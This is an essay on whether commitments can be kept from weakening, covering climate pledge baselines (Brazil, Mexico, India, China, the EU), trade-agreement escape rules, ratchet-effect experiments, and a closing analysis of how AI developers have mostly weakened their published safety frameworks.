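In 2015 Brazil pledged to cut its emissions to 37% below their 2005 level by 2025, and gave 43% by 2030 as an indicative figure. Its December 2020 update kept the 37% target and made the 43% a commitment. By then Brazil had raised its estimate of its 2005 emissions from 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent (a unit that combines all greenhouse gases by their warming effect), according to Enerdata's *Brazil updates its NDC again*.

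A 43% cut leaves 57% of the baseline, so Brazil could emit 2.1 × 0.57, or about 1.2 billion tonnes, in 2030 under the first pledge and 2.8 × 0.57, or about 1.6 billion, under the second. Permitted emissions rose by a third although the percentage cut stayed the same. To keep the old ceiling with the new baseline, Brazil would have had to pledge a cut of about 57%.

The new estimate came from a national report to the UN. Rainforest Foundation Norway's *Brazil increases emission allowance in new climate plan* compares it with more recent emissions. Brazil emitted 1.57 billion tonnes in 2019. Relative to that level, the first pledge required a cut of nearly a quarter by 2030, while the second allowed a slight increase.

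Governments can have good reason to revise emissions estimates, since deforestation is hard to measure and they are supposed to improve their data. If better data had raised the figures for every year by a third, a 43% cut would have required the same effort as before, while a ceiling fixed at 1.2 billion tonnes would have become much stricter by accident. But this is a weak defence of Brazil's pledge, because the revised data show that emissions had already fallen by more than half, from 2.8 billion tonnes in 2005 to 1.3 billion in 2010. Brazil had therefore gone well past a 43% cut five years before it made its first pledge.

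Climate Action Tracker (2021), a research project that rates governments' climate policies, concluded that Brazil had used the new data to weaken its targets. The project leaves out forests and other land use when it rates countries, and on that basis it estimated that the 2030 target allowed emissions 27% higher than when Brazil ratified the Paris Agreement in 2016. The project's *Climate Target Update Tracker* calls the update backsliding that breaks the progression requirement.

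At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, Brazil raised its 2030 target to a 50% cut from 2005 emissions, and it submitted the new target in 2022. It also revised its estimate of 2005 emissions again. Climate Action Network's *Brazil's NDC Magic* puts the new estimate 400 million tonnes above the original.

| Brazil's pledge | 2005 emissions (billion tonnes) | Cut by 2030 | Permitted in 2030 (billion tonnes) |
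|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.1 | 43% | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 2.8 | 43% | 1.6 |
| 2022 | About 2.5 | 50% | About 1.25 |

The Climate Observatory, a network of Brazilian environmental groups, told The Independent that the 50% target only returned Brazil to the level of its 2015 pledge. Enerdata puts the emissions it allowed slightly above that level. By either account, the promised percentage cut was seven points higher than in 2015, but permitted emissions were no lower. In 2023 a new government restored the original ceiling. It set the 2030 target at 1.2 billion tonnes and described this as a 53% cut.

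### Mexico's forecast and the court

Mexico measured its target against a forecast of what it would emit in 2030 without any climate policy. In 2015 it pledged to emit 22% less than that forecast, or 36% less with foreign support. Its 2020 update kept both percentages but raised the forecast. Greenpeace calculated that this would allow another 14 million tonnes of emissions. With a 22% cut, that implies the forecast rose by about 18 million tonnes.

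The change was small compared with Brazil's, at roughly 2% of Mexico's target level. But forecasts are easier to adjust than historical data, because nobody will ever observe what Mexico would have emitted in 2030 without climate policy. An old estimate for 2005 can be shown to be wrong by a new inventory. If a government raises its forecast by assuming faster economic growth, outsiders can argue that the assumption looks generous, but they can't prove it wrong.

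Greenpeace sued, arguing that the update violated a principle of non-regression in human rights law, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Greenpeace v Instituto Nacional de Ecologia y Cambio Climatico and others*. Greenpeace also objected that Mexico had dropped two other commitments, to let emissions peak in 2026 and to halve them by 2050. A judge ruled against Greenpeace in July 2021, and Greenpeace appealed. An administrative appeals court then suspended the 2020 pledge, as Energía Debate's *Compromisos climáticos de México deben ser más ambiciosos y progresivos* reported. *What should Mexico do?* dates the suspension to 1 October 2021. The earlier targets came back into effect, including the one for 2050, according to Climate Action Tracker (2022).

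Greenpeace had a calculation in tonnes and a national court willing to hear its case, and the Paris Agreement provides neither. In November 2022 Mexico submitted a new pledge with a 35% cut.

### India's target per unit of output

India's main target limits its emissions intensity, which means emissions per unit of GDP. If GDP grows at a rate *g* each year and intensity declines at a rate *d*, then:

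emissions growth = (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) − 1

The figures below are illustrative and assume that GDP grows by 6.5% a year.

| Yearly decline in intensity | Yearly growth in emissions | Emissions after five years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4% | 130 |
| 2% | 4.4% | 124 |
| 6.1% | 0% | 100 |

An intensity target can therefore rise at every renewal while emissions grow faster. Suppose a country aims to have its intensity 45% below the 2005 level by 2030. If intensity then falls by 1% a year, it will be about 48% below the 2005 level in 2035. If it falls by 2% a year, it will be about 50% below. A country that had been managing 2% could pledge 48% for 2035 and truthfully say its new target was higher than its old one, even though it planned to reduce intensity more slowly than before.

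India's NDC for 2035 looks stronger than its previous one but allows emissions to grow faster, according to *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet*, a University of Maryland analysis. India raised all three of its numerical targets, so it met the progression requirement as written. But the new NDC requires emissions intensity to fall only half as fast as the previous one did. The analysis applied the same GDP growth to both pledges, testing rates from 5% to 8% a year. At every rate, India's emissions could grow faster each year from 2030 to 2035 than from 2020 to 2030.

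India will probably emit less than its target allows. *The new NDCs for 2035* (Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for the Dutch environment agency PBL, finds that India's existing policies lead to lower emissions than its pledge does, though it stresses how uncertain such projections are. So the slower pace in the NDC doesn't show that India is doing less, but it would allow a future government to do less and still keep the pledge.

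### China's unknown peak and the EU's boundaries

China pledged in its 2035 NDC to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 7% to 10% from their peak, without giving a figure for the peak. If emissions peak at 14 billion tonnes, a 7% cut leaves about 13 billion. If they peak at 15 billion, a 10% cut leaves 13.5 billion, so the larger percentage cut would allow more emissions.

Brazil's baseline changed because the government revised its estimates of past emissions. China's baseline is its emissions in a peak year still to come, so every extra tonne it emits that year raises the amount it may emit in 2035. The Maryland analysis treats this choice of baseline as another use of the freedom that India's pledge illustrates.

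In other respects China's new pledge is plainly stronger. The previous one required carbon dioxide emissions to peak before 2030 and their intensity to fall, whereas the new one covers all greenhouse gases and calls for an actual reduction. Article 4.3 gives no guidance on how to weigh a better type of target against an undefined starting point.

The EU's 2035 NDC raises a question about accounting boundaries, which determine the emissions and removals a country counts in its total. Suppose a region emitted 100 units in 1990 and pledges a 66% cut, which leaves 34. If it may subtract 4 units of carbon absorbed by its forests, its factories, cars and farms can emit 38 units and it can still report a 66% cut. A government that widens its accounting boundary to include such removals in a new pledge can therefore report progress without cutting emissions any further.

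The boundary affects how much further the EU's new pledge goes than the old one, but it is unlikely to make the new pledge weaker. The EU's target for 2030 is a cut of at least 55% from 1990, which leaves at most 45% of 1990 emissions. For 2035 it has pledged a cut of 66% to 73%, which leaves 27% to 34%. Accounting choices would have to hide emissions equal to at least 11% of the 1990 total to cancel the improvement. Within the pledged range, a 66% cut would allow about a quarter more emissions than a 73% cut.

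### Whether the new round went further than the last

The UN's newest synthesis report covers 127 national climate pledges (NDCs) from 154 parties, since the EU and its members share one. The UN climate secretariat received them between January 2024 and August 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Insights from the latest UNEP Emissions Gap Report*. If governments carry them out, global emissions in 2035 will be 6% below their 2019 level, or 9% below if countries also meet their conditional targets, which often depend on foreign support. The 6% cut is about a tenth of what is needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*.

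A year earlier the UN had estimated a 10% cut. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement, and the UN has replaced many modelled estimates with actual pledges. The 2025 synthesis covered only 64 NDCs, from countries with about 30% of global emissions. It found that these early submitters, who were not typical of all countries, had improved as a group, with new pledges that would bring their emissions 6% below earlier projections, according to TheCable's *UN projects 10% global emissions decline by 2035* (2025).

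The UN Environment Programme's latest report, which Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises, estimates that current pledges would cut emissions by 11% to 15% by 2035. Hooijschuur and colleagues expect a cut of 8% to 9% if countries don't meet their conditional targets. The estimates differ partly because Hooijschuur and colleagues compare 2035 with 2019, while the programme compares it with 2025, when emissions were higher. Hooijschuur and colleagues expect emissions to fall to between 51 and 51.5 billion tonnes, which is about 12% below the 58.4 billion tonnes that the programme estimates for 2025.

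Those estimates also assume that China, India, Russia and others emit only what their current policies imply, which is less than their pledges permit. Hooijschuur and colleagues calculate that if these countries instead emitted as much as their pledges permit, the total for 2035 would be 6 to 6.8 billion tonnes higher and would exceed what the world would emit under current policies.

Hooijschuur and colleagues find that the 2035 pledges bring global emissions about 2.5 billion tonnes lower than the previous round's pledges for 2030. But a 1.5°C pathway requires emissions to fall much faster, so the gap between the pledges and that pathway is 6 billion tonnes wider in 2035 than in 2030.

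The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* covers only carbon dioxide from energy. It estimates that these emissions would grow by 0.4% a year until 2035 under the new pledges, or fall by 0.3% a year if countries meet their conditional targets. The pledges made around the Glasgow conference implied a decline of about 1% a year. Some of the deterioration is due to the American withdrawal, since the agency no longer counts the American pledge.

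Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects that the world would warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if governments met all their 2030 and 2035 targets and did nothing more. The previous year's assessment projected the same amount of warming.

There does not seem to be a published count, using a common measure, of how many countries progressed, stood still or regressed. Nearly all of them left their 2030 targets unchanged. Hooijschuur and colleagues report that 104 of the 180 parties with an active NDC had set a 2035 target by March 2026, but only about 15 of those had also changed their 2030 targets, and together they produce about 1% of global emissions.

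Of the fourteen members of the G20 group of large economies assessed for 2035, eight have targets on or below a straight line from their 2030 pledge to their net zero date. Canada, Indonesia, Russia and Türkiye will mostly have to cut emissions slightly faster after 2035, and China and India will have to speed up more. This test is useful, but each country chose its own net zero date, and a later date makes the test easier to pass.

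Comparing the pledges with current policies gives a different order. Brazil's pledge requires much more than its policies will deliver, while the pledges of the EU, Japan and South Africa require about as much as their policies will deliver. The pledges of China, India and Russia require less, so any of these three could have improved on its previous pledge without committing to anything new.

### Why countries want to choose their own measure

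*The Paris Agreement Turns 10* (Kustova, Dietz and colleagues, 2025) describes the agreement's loose structure as a deliberate response to the failures of the Kyoto Protocol. Letting each country write its own pledge avoided much of the resistance that binding targets would have met, and almost every country joined. The same flexibility made pledges less strict and harder to compare. The paper finds wide differences in baselines, target years and methods, which persist partly because the guidance on nationally determined contributions (NDCs) gave developing countries more latitude as a compromise.

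Some of that latitude is sensible. If India's economy grows by 5% a year for ten years, it will be 63% larger, and at 8% it will have more than doubled. A ceiling in tonnes set for 5% growth could be very painful at 8%, and one set for 8% would require nothing at 5%. An intensity target adjusts to actual growth. Many poorer countries also cannot say what they will achieve until they know how much foreign support they will get. By 2024, 111 of the 195 parties had submitted NDCs that depended partly on such support.

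A country can also permit faster growth in emissions without taking more than a fair share. Hooijschuur and colleagues compared the pledges with several ways of dividing the world's remaining emissions. The pledges of India, China and Türkiye are consistent with 1.5°C under a method that gives everyone an equal share over time and takes past emissions into account, while those of the EU and Britain are consistent only under other methods. At four successive climate conferences, developing countries have opposed attempts to align national pathways more closely, arguing that this would ignore differences in responsibility and capacity.

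Supporters can also point to results. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November climate conference in Antalya, credits the agreement with helping to lower expected warming from more than 4°C, on some projections, to about 2.6°C, and counts 167 parties with new NDCs. Cheaper solar panels and batteries presumably account for some of the improvement, and it is hard to say how much would have happened without the agreement.

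These arguments are good reasons to let countries choose different kinds of target, but much weaker reasons to let a country change its baseline between pledges without adjusting the target. When Brazil revised its data, it could have kept a percentage target and raised it to 57%.

### A common test in tonnes

American appliance law requires the Department of Energy to convert an efficiency standard whenever it changes the test in a way that alters the measured efficiency. In 2023 the department introduced a tougher test for central air conditioners, and a minimum rating of 14 became 13.4 to keep the required efficiency the same. The law's anti-backsliding provision works because everyone uses the same rating scale, the baseline is a published standard, and a court can check the department's comparison. Any non-backsliding clause needs a unit, a fixed baseline and a judge other than the party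 it binds. The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own unit and baseline, and it appoints no such judge. AI developers' safety frameworks often lack even a unit, because many of their commitments are in words rather than numbers.

The Maryland analysis proposes that experts working on the global stocktake convert each country's old and new NDCs into absolute emissions, in tonnes, to see which permits more. Countries could still choose any type of target.

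If the experts applied Brazil's revised 2005 figure to both of its pledges, they would get 1.6 billion tonnes each time and conclude that the pledge had not changed. To avoid this, they would have to record the old pledge as 1.2 billion tonnes when Brazil made it, and adjust that figure later only if better data also changed the estimate of Brazil's current emissions. For China, they would need a figure for peak emissions, which only China could supply in advance.

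To assess India's pledge, the experts would have to assume a rate of GDP growth, and India might reasonably object to their choice. But the Maryland result held at every rate from 5% to 8%, so they wouldn't have needed to pick one. They could report a regression only where a pledge was weaker under every plausible assumption, and call the rest unclear. This test would miss some weakened pledges, but a country that failed it would have little room to dispute the method.

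A test in tonnes would still miss pledges that are too loose to reduce emissions. If a country expects to emit 10 units, lowering its target from 13 to 12 would pass the test without requiring it to emit less than it already expects to. To catch this, the experts would have to compare the target with a forecast, and forecasts have the weakness that Greenpeace identified in Mexico's pledge.

Estimates of future warming can also fall because experts change their methods. In 2025 the expected warming under full implementation of the pledges fell from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that drop to new methods and projects that the American withdrawal will cancel another 0.1°C. A fair comparison would have to use the same version of the model for old and new pledges.

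The parties would have to change the stocktake's rules before the experts could publish results by country. Independent groups can apply the test without permission, as Climate Action Tracker in effect did with Brazil, but governments are free to ignore them. Mayer considers the progression requirements rather ineffective at present but thinks new methods and institutions could improve them. Governments that have controlled their own baselines for a decade have little reason to make such changes quickly.

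## Whether commitments that are hard to weaken start out weaker

Converting every climate pledge into tonnes of emissions would make it harder for governments to weaken their pledges unnoticed, but a government that expected this might pledge less to begin with. Critics of ratchets and other non-backsliding clauses similarly argue that a party that cannot relax a promise later will promise less at the start, or nothing.

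Suppose the bicycle country's trading partners offer it concessions worth 8, in whatever unit its government uses to weigh political gains against losses, if it promises to keep its duty at 10%. The country sees a one-in-five chance that it will later need a 30% duty, and it would then lose 50 if it couldn't charge one. A promise it could never relax has an expected loss of 10, so it refuses the offer, or promises only to keep the duty no higher than 30%. If it could get out of the promise by giving compensation that it values at 20, the expected loss would be 4, and it would accept.

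The example assumes that the government looks ahead. Trade negotiators clearly did so in 1947, when they wrote a withdrawal procedure into the GATT, but ministers who expect to leave office soon may care little about a loss ten years away. It also assumes that someone will enforce the promise. A government that doubts this has little reason to hold back. Finally, it assumes that the offer stays at 8 whether or not the promise is permanent. Exporters should value a permanent promise more, and if they offered 12 for it, the government would accept. So the objection holds only where permanence harms the party making the promise more than it benefits the party receiving it.

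### Setting a price or giving the other side a veto

Lawyers distinguish two ways of protecting a promise that a party may later want to withdraw. A liability rule lets the party withdraw the promise if it pays for the harm, while a property rule requires the other side's consent. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced this distinction in 1972 for domestic law. A town that wants land for a park can usually take it and pay the owner its value, but a neighbour who wants it has to persuade the owner to sell.

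Suppose the bicycle country gains 10 by raising its bicycle duty, and its only foreign supplier loses 6. Economists would call withdrawing the promise efficient, because the two countries together gain 4. If the supplier lost 14 instead, they would together lose 4.

| Rule | Gain of 10, loss of 6 | Gain of 10, loss of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Free to change | Withdraws and pays nothing | Withdraws, for a joint loss of 4 |
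| Liability rule | Withdraws, pays 6 and keeps 4 | Keeps the promise |
| Property rule | Withdraws if they agree on a price between 6 and 10 | Keeps the promise |
| Absolute bar | Keeps the promise and forgoes a joint gain of 4 | Keeps the promise |

With one supplier and known figures, a price and a veto lead to the same decisions. With many suppliers, a veto can block an efficient change. If twelve countries each lose 0.5, their total loss is still 6, but if each refuses to consent for less than 1, the bicycle country would have to pay 12 to gain 10. A liability rule avoids this problem but requires someone to value the harm correctly. Officials would prevent a useful change if they put the loss of 6 at 11, and permit a harmful one if they put the loss of 14 at 8.

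Schwartz and Sykes (2002), in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*, argue that governments wanted to allow efficient withdrawal from commitments. Under Article XXVIII of the GATT, a country can raise its tariff ceiling without its partners' consent, and they can retaliate only equivalently. When harm is hard to value, there is usually a stronger case for a property rule, which would require the partners' consent. But Schwartz and Sykes think the danger that members would hold out outweighs that consideration in the WTO, which then had 144 members.

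Schwartz and Sykes interpret the WTO's dispute system in the same way. When the EU kept banana tariffs that a panel had ruled illegal, the United States argued that its retaliation did not need to match the damage precisely, because the aim was to induce compliance. The arbitrators allowed only retaliation equivalent to the damage. Schwartz and Sykes conclude that the EU could lawfully go on breaking the rule if it accepted this retaliation.

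The trade lawyer John Jackson cited eleven provisions of the WTO agreements to show that retaliation does not excuse a breach. Schwartz and Sykes concede that the provisions reasonably support this view, but answer that governments would have agreed on heavier penalties if they had wanted compliance in every case. However, a government that breaches a commitment also loses credibility in later negotiations, so a light formal penalty does not prove that members consider breach acceptable as long as the government accepts the penalty.

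Joost Pauwelyn, another trade lawyer, holds that property rules are the WTO's default and that liability rules cover particular issues. In *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation*, Maggi and Staiger (2011) cite the bans on import quotas and export subsidies as examples of property rules, and Article XXVIII as an example of a liability rule. On this view, a government may raise a tariff above its ceiling if it compensates its trading partners, but compensation does not entitle it to impose a quota.

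Schwartz and Sykes also use "efficient" in a narrow sense. They assume that governments sign trade agreements to increase their own political support, so the 10 and the 6 stand for votes, campaign contributions and graft. A withdrawal can be efficient in this sense and still leave the public in both countries worse off.

### When compensation is itself wasteful

Governments hardly ever compensate each other in cash. Maggi and Staiger knew of only two trade disputes with cash payments. Governments usually adjust other tariffs instead, and tariffs are an expensive way to help anyone. Maggi and Staiger cite an estimate that for each job saved by special import protection, American consumers paid over six times a manufacturing worker's average annual pay.

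Suppose every 2 units of compensation that reach the supplier cost the bicycle country 3. Full compensation of 6 then costs it 9. If the higher duty gains it 10, it still withdraws its promise, but the transfer wastes 3 of the 4 units the two would otherwise gain together. If the duty gains it only 8, it keeps the promise, even though that gain exceeds the supplier's loss of 6. If the agreement instead sets compensation at 4, the country pays 6 and therefore withdraws whenever it gains more than the supplier loses, but the supplier is left 2 short. In Maggi and Staiger's model too, the best level of compensation is less than the full loss.

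Maggi and Staiger model an importing and an exporting government that sign an agreement before they know how much the importer will gain from protection, and can renegotiate once they find out. The governments cannot make the agreement conditional on that gain because no court can verify it. Maggi and Staiger find that a liability rule is best when the governments are very uncertain about their joint gain from protection, and a property rule is best when they are fairly sure. If the right policy will hardly vary, the benefit of flexibility is too small to justify the waste involved in compensation.

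The objection to ratchets is therefore strongest for unpredictable subjects. In this model, a property rule can also give the importer the right to protect its industry, which amounts to no promise. If the parties are fairly sure that protection will be the better policy, they do best to leave the subject out of the agreement.

Maggi and Staiger also challenge the standard view that a liability rule (a price) works better than a property rule (a veto) when bargaining is difficult. In their model, governments never renegotiate a property rule if it was the right choice initially, so bargaining costs don't matter. They sometimes renegotiate a liability rule, with the exporter paying the importer to keep its market open, and bargaining costs reduce the benefit. Schwartz and Sykes saw a large membership as a reason to prefer a liability rule, but in this model it could be a reason to prefer a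 property rule.

In the published version, Maggi and Staiger (2015) find that unequal bargaining power also favours property rules. In the earlier draft, they explain that a powerful importer can threaten to withdraw and then demand a lot from exporters in return for not doing so. The EU would be well placed to do this because it can complete changes that many exporters oppose.

Beshkar (2016) more firmly favors a liability rule for escape provisions. In that model, a property rule leads to too much retaliation, and parties do better if an arbitrator decides how much the withdrawing country owes. The WTO's services agreement, which lets arbitrators rule on compensation, is fairly close to this.

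There is little historical evidence for these models. Maggi and Staiger cite Hoda's count of 56 tariff renegotiations from 1980 to 1989 and 8 from 1995 to 1999. They think a general shift in the WTO from liability rules towards property rules could explain why compensation became rarer. But Article XXVIII remained a liability rule throughout, so the fall in tariff renegotiations probably had other causes as well.

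### Holding back to keep the target low

A party may also hold back because success would raise what others expect of it. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman built a simple mathematical model of it in 1980, with managers of Soviet-style factories in mind.

Suppose a factory manager earns a bonus of $10 for every unit above target, and each year the planners move the target halfway to what the factory produced. One extra unit this year earns $10, but it raises next year's target by 0.5, the following year's by 0.25, the next by 0.125, and so on. These increases add up to one unit, so the manager eventually loses the $10 and gains only from having had the money early.

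If the planners close a share *λ* of the gap each year and the manager discounts future income at a rate *r*, the manager keeps this share of the bonus:

*r* / (*r* + *λ*)

With a discount rate of 10% and half the gap closed each year, that is one-sixth, or $1.67. At a discount rate of 100%, the manager would keep two-thirds, or $6.67. The ratchet effect is therefore strongest for people who care most about the future. A minister who expects to lose the next election has much less reason to hold back on an initial commitment.

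A party has an incentive to hold back whatever would raise its minimum. Under the CPTPP ratchet, the minimum follows a country's actual law, so Australia has a reason not to try out a 60% cap on foreign ownership of its airlines. Under the Paris Agreement, each pledge has to go beyond the last one, whatever the country has achieved since. A government can therefore cut emissions quickly and still keep its next minimum low by promising less than it expects to do.

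The pledges of India, China and Russia fit this prediction, since all three require less than current policies will deliver. But a government might also pledge this little because it fears missing its target, and cheaper solar panels could have made a target easy to meet even if it was demanding when it was set.

There seems to be no direct test of the airline example. Researchers could compare how often CPTPP members open sectors covered by the ratchet with how often they open sectors they reserved. But countries reserve the industries they are most reluctant to open, so they might open the ratcheted sectors more often even if the ratchet discouraged opening.

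### Whether escape routes lead to tighter promises

Every WTO member can use Article XXVIII, so researchers can't compare members that have it with members that don't. They have studied antidumping duties instead. A government can impose these on imports that it finds foreign companies are selling at unfairly low prices, even if this raises the total duty above its tariff ceiling. Like safeguards, they leave the ceiling unchanged. But a country can use them only if it has a domestic procedure for investigating complaints, and not every country does.

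*Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt 2008) finds that countries with a domestic antidumping procedure are more likely to join the WTO, accept tighter tariff bindings and charge lower tariffs. This is what the objection to ratchets predicts, since these governments have a way out of their commitments when they need one.

The causation could also run the other way. Joining the WTO makes a country more likely to adopt an antidumping procedure, and a government that has accepted tight tariff ceilings has more use for one. Kucik and Reinhardt's statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about why countries adopt these procedures. A country that can run complicated antidumping investigations probably also has a capable trade ministry and a government committed to open trade, and either could lead it to accept tighter ceilings.

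Ketterer (2015), in *Antidumping Use and Its Effect on Trade Liberalization*, compares products within the EU rather than comparing countries. Of the 6,873 product lines in the data, the EU opened antidumping investigations on 257 between 1988 and 1994. In the Uruguay Round, it then cut its tariff ceilings on those products by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points for the rest. Ketterer tests the explanation that an industry with another source of protection resists tariff cuts less.

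Steel accounts for much of the raw difference. It made up 68 of the 257 products, and the EU cut its steel ceilings by 5.1 points on average. If those 68 products received the average steel cut, leaving steel out of both groups would reduce the difference from 0.9 points to about 0.5. Ketterer still finds a significant effect after controlling for political pressure and for the concessions other countries offered. The result also holds in a check for reverse causation, which could arise if industries that expected large cuts rushed to file complaints.

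However, *Does antidumping use contribute to trade liberalization in developing countries?* (Moore and Zanardi, 2009) examined 23 developing countries from 1988 to 2004 and found no sign that antidumping duties helped to bring tariffs down. In some countries, past use of these duties may even have slowed tariff reductions.

Ketterer objects that Moore and Zanardi used broad industry averages, which can hide what happens to individual products. They also measured applied tariffs, while Ketterer measured tariff ceilings, which better reflect what governments are willing to promise. But Ketterer studied only one rich economy in one negotiation. Both papers examine where governments used antidumping duties, so neither can detect whether a government promised more because it knew it had this escape route, even if it never used it.

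### The room governments leave under their ceilings

Many governments, including Brazil's, charge tariffs far below their ceilings. If the government in the opening example could not relax its promise, it would likewise bind its duty at 30% and continue to charge 10%. The EU charges tariffs close to its ceilings, perhaps because it can renegotiate more easily than smaller economies can.

But exporters also care more about the EU market. A large importer's tariffs can push down the prices exporters receive, so they have good reason to demand a low ceiling from it and much less reason to use their bargaining power on a small importer. Across the WTO, importers with more power over prices tend to have lower ceilings. A small country may therefore have a high ceiling because it feared being unable to raise a low one, or because nobody pressed it for a lower one. The size of the gap is consistent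 with either explanation.

Governments whose tariffs are already close to their ceilings are less likely to raise ordinary tariffs, but more likely to use antidumping duties and safeguards. So a tight ceiling restrains them, though they replace some of the lost protection with these other measures. The link Kucik and Reinhardt found between escape routes and tight ceilings could therefore partly reflect governments looking for a way around ceilings they had already accepted.

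### Laboratory tests of pledges that may not fall

Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different countries, because researchers can assign the rules. In a typical public goods game, each player has some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. Suppose every $1 in the fund pays 50 cents to each of four players. The group gets $2 for each $1 contributed, but the contributor gets back only 50 cents, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes all their money, while each player earns more by keeping their own.

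Gallier and Sturm (2021), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, tested two rules against weakening in a game of this kind played over several periods. One rule, like a ratchet, required players to contribute at least as much as they had in the previous period. The other required them to contribute more each period, like progression under the Paris Agreement.

Players started significantly lower because they knew that a generous contribution would raise their own minimum later. Contributions then increased, but not by enough to make up for the low start. For example, a player who gives $10 in each of four periods contributes $40 in total, while one who starts at $5 and adds $2 each period contributes only $32, despite ending at $11. Someone who looked only at the trend would think the second player was doing better.

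This is the clearest evidence that a rule against weakening can reduce what people offer at the start. But the players held back mainly because free-riders could exploit them once their minimum had risen. The opening example involves a different fear, that circumstances will change and make the promise too expensive to keep. Players in a laboratory also have only a few dollars at stake and no voters or industries to answer to.

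Theory had given some reason to expect a better result. Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that parties can build cooperation through small steps, each taken in response to what the others have done. In later models, this worked especially well when nobody could take back what they had already given, and most early experiments agreed. But a player who cannot take back last year's $10 can still limit their losses by giving nothing this year if the others stop contributing. A ratchet removes that defence by requiring the player to give at least $10 again.

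A newer paper, *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, uses simulations and laboratory data to separate the effects of frequency and ratcheting, and its title states the conclusion. For the Paris Agreement, this suggests that asking for pledges more often than every five years might achieve more than insisting that each one goes beyond the last.

Another answer to free-riding is to make pledges conditional. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each country pass a law stating what it will do if others do enough. One country might offer to cut 1 billion tonnes for every 2 billion cut worldwide, with its own cut capped at 10 billion. If three others each offer 8 billion on condition that the world cuts at least 30 billion, the total comes to 34 billion and all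 four offers become binding. A country hit by a recession could change its offer on its own, and the others' obligations would adjust automatically.

In a simple simulation, the proposal produced better results than having no negotiations, though not the best available. Results in a more realistic climate model were mixed. The proposal also depends on countries keeping to their own laws.

### Why a party might want a promise it cannot easily relax

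Others learn little from a promise that a government can withdraw for free. Suppose one government has a 10% chance of withdrawing its promise and another has a 70% chance, and each would receive concessions worth 5 for making it. If withdrawal is free, both make the promise, and exporters cannot tell them apart. If withdrawal costs 10, the promise has an expected cost of 1 for the reliable government and 7 for the unreliable one, so only the reliable one makes it. Fewer governments make promises, but exporters can rely on the promises that are made when they plan. A charge for withdrawing is enough to produce this result, so the argument supports compensated renegotiation as much as an outright bar.

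Climate pledges show signs of the same problem. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested "pledge and review" in a laboratory game in 2016. When players expected a review, they announced higher pledges but contributed little more. If a rule led governments to pledge less, some of the lost pledges might therefore be ones they would not have kept.

A better argument for an outright bar is that it can protect a government from its own industries. If bicycle makers know that the government can raise the duty in return for compensation, they have a reason to keep lobbying for it, especially since most of the burden will fall on other industries. Much of the government's gain of 10 from withdrawing may be the bicycle makers' political support. Schwartz and Sykes count that support as a benefit, while defenders of a bar see it as pressure that the promise should help the government resist. Under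 a bar, a minister can tell the industry that lobbying for a higher duty is pointless.

Some of the lobbying will move to other forms of protection, and a bar cannot stop a government willing to break its promise. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* argues that this is part of the WTO's trouble, because its rulings overturned many safeguards. That left large economies with fewer lawful ways to respond to import surges, which made cooperation between them harder to sustain.

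## How AI developers amend their safety frameworks

A rule against weakening AI safety frameworks would apply to documents that developers often rewrite and mostly make less demanding. In September 2026, Zhu measured these changes in the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit. Seven of them had published at least two versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver.

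Zhu divided each older version into individual commitments, looked for the corresponding passage in the next version, and searched the newer text for commitments that had no predecessor. This comparison yielded 710 entries across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment counts as weaker if, for example, it moves down a scale of obligation from "we will" to "we aim to", "we may" or a recommendation.

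### Three weakenings for every strengthening

Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared, or survived only in another document or a list of recommendations. The share stays between 67% and 78% when Zhu leaves out any one developer.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
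| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

The 75% figure excludes new commitments. If each new commitment counts as a strengthening, the weakened, removed and moved commitments make up 48% of all material changes. In Meta's revision, 70 changes increased what the company committed to do and 11 reduced it. A ratchet that protected each commitment separately would still have blocked those 11. A ratchet that protected the overall level of protection, as the EU-UK clause on the environment does, would have required someone to decide whether 57 new commitments made up for the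 11 reductions.

Some individual commitments are just as hard to judge. Meta's old framework ruled out external release of a model whose tests showed a high risk of catastrophe. The new one allows release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards can withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate. The consequence of a bad test result is milder, but Meta has to meet a more specific standard of evidence. Zhu counts mixed changes like this as weakenings, and without them the share of weakenings falls from 75% to 70%.

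Other changes removed details that a ratchet would need. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 replaced this with "historical rates". This removed the unit and the baseline, although DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

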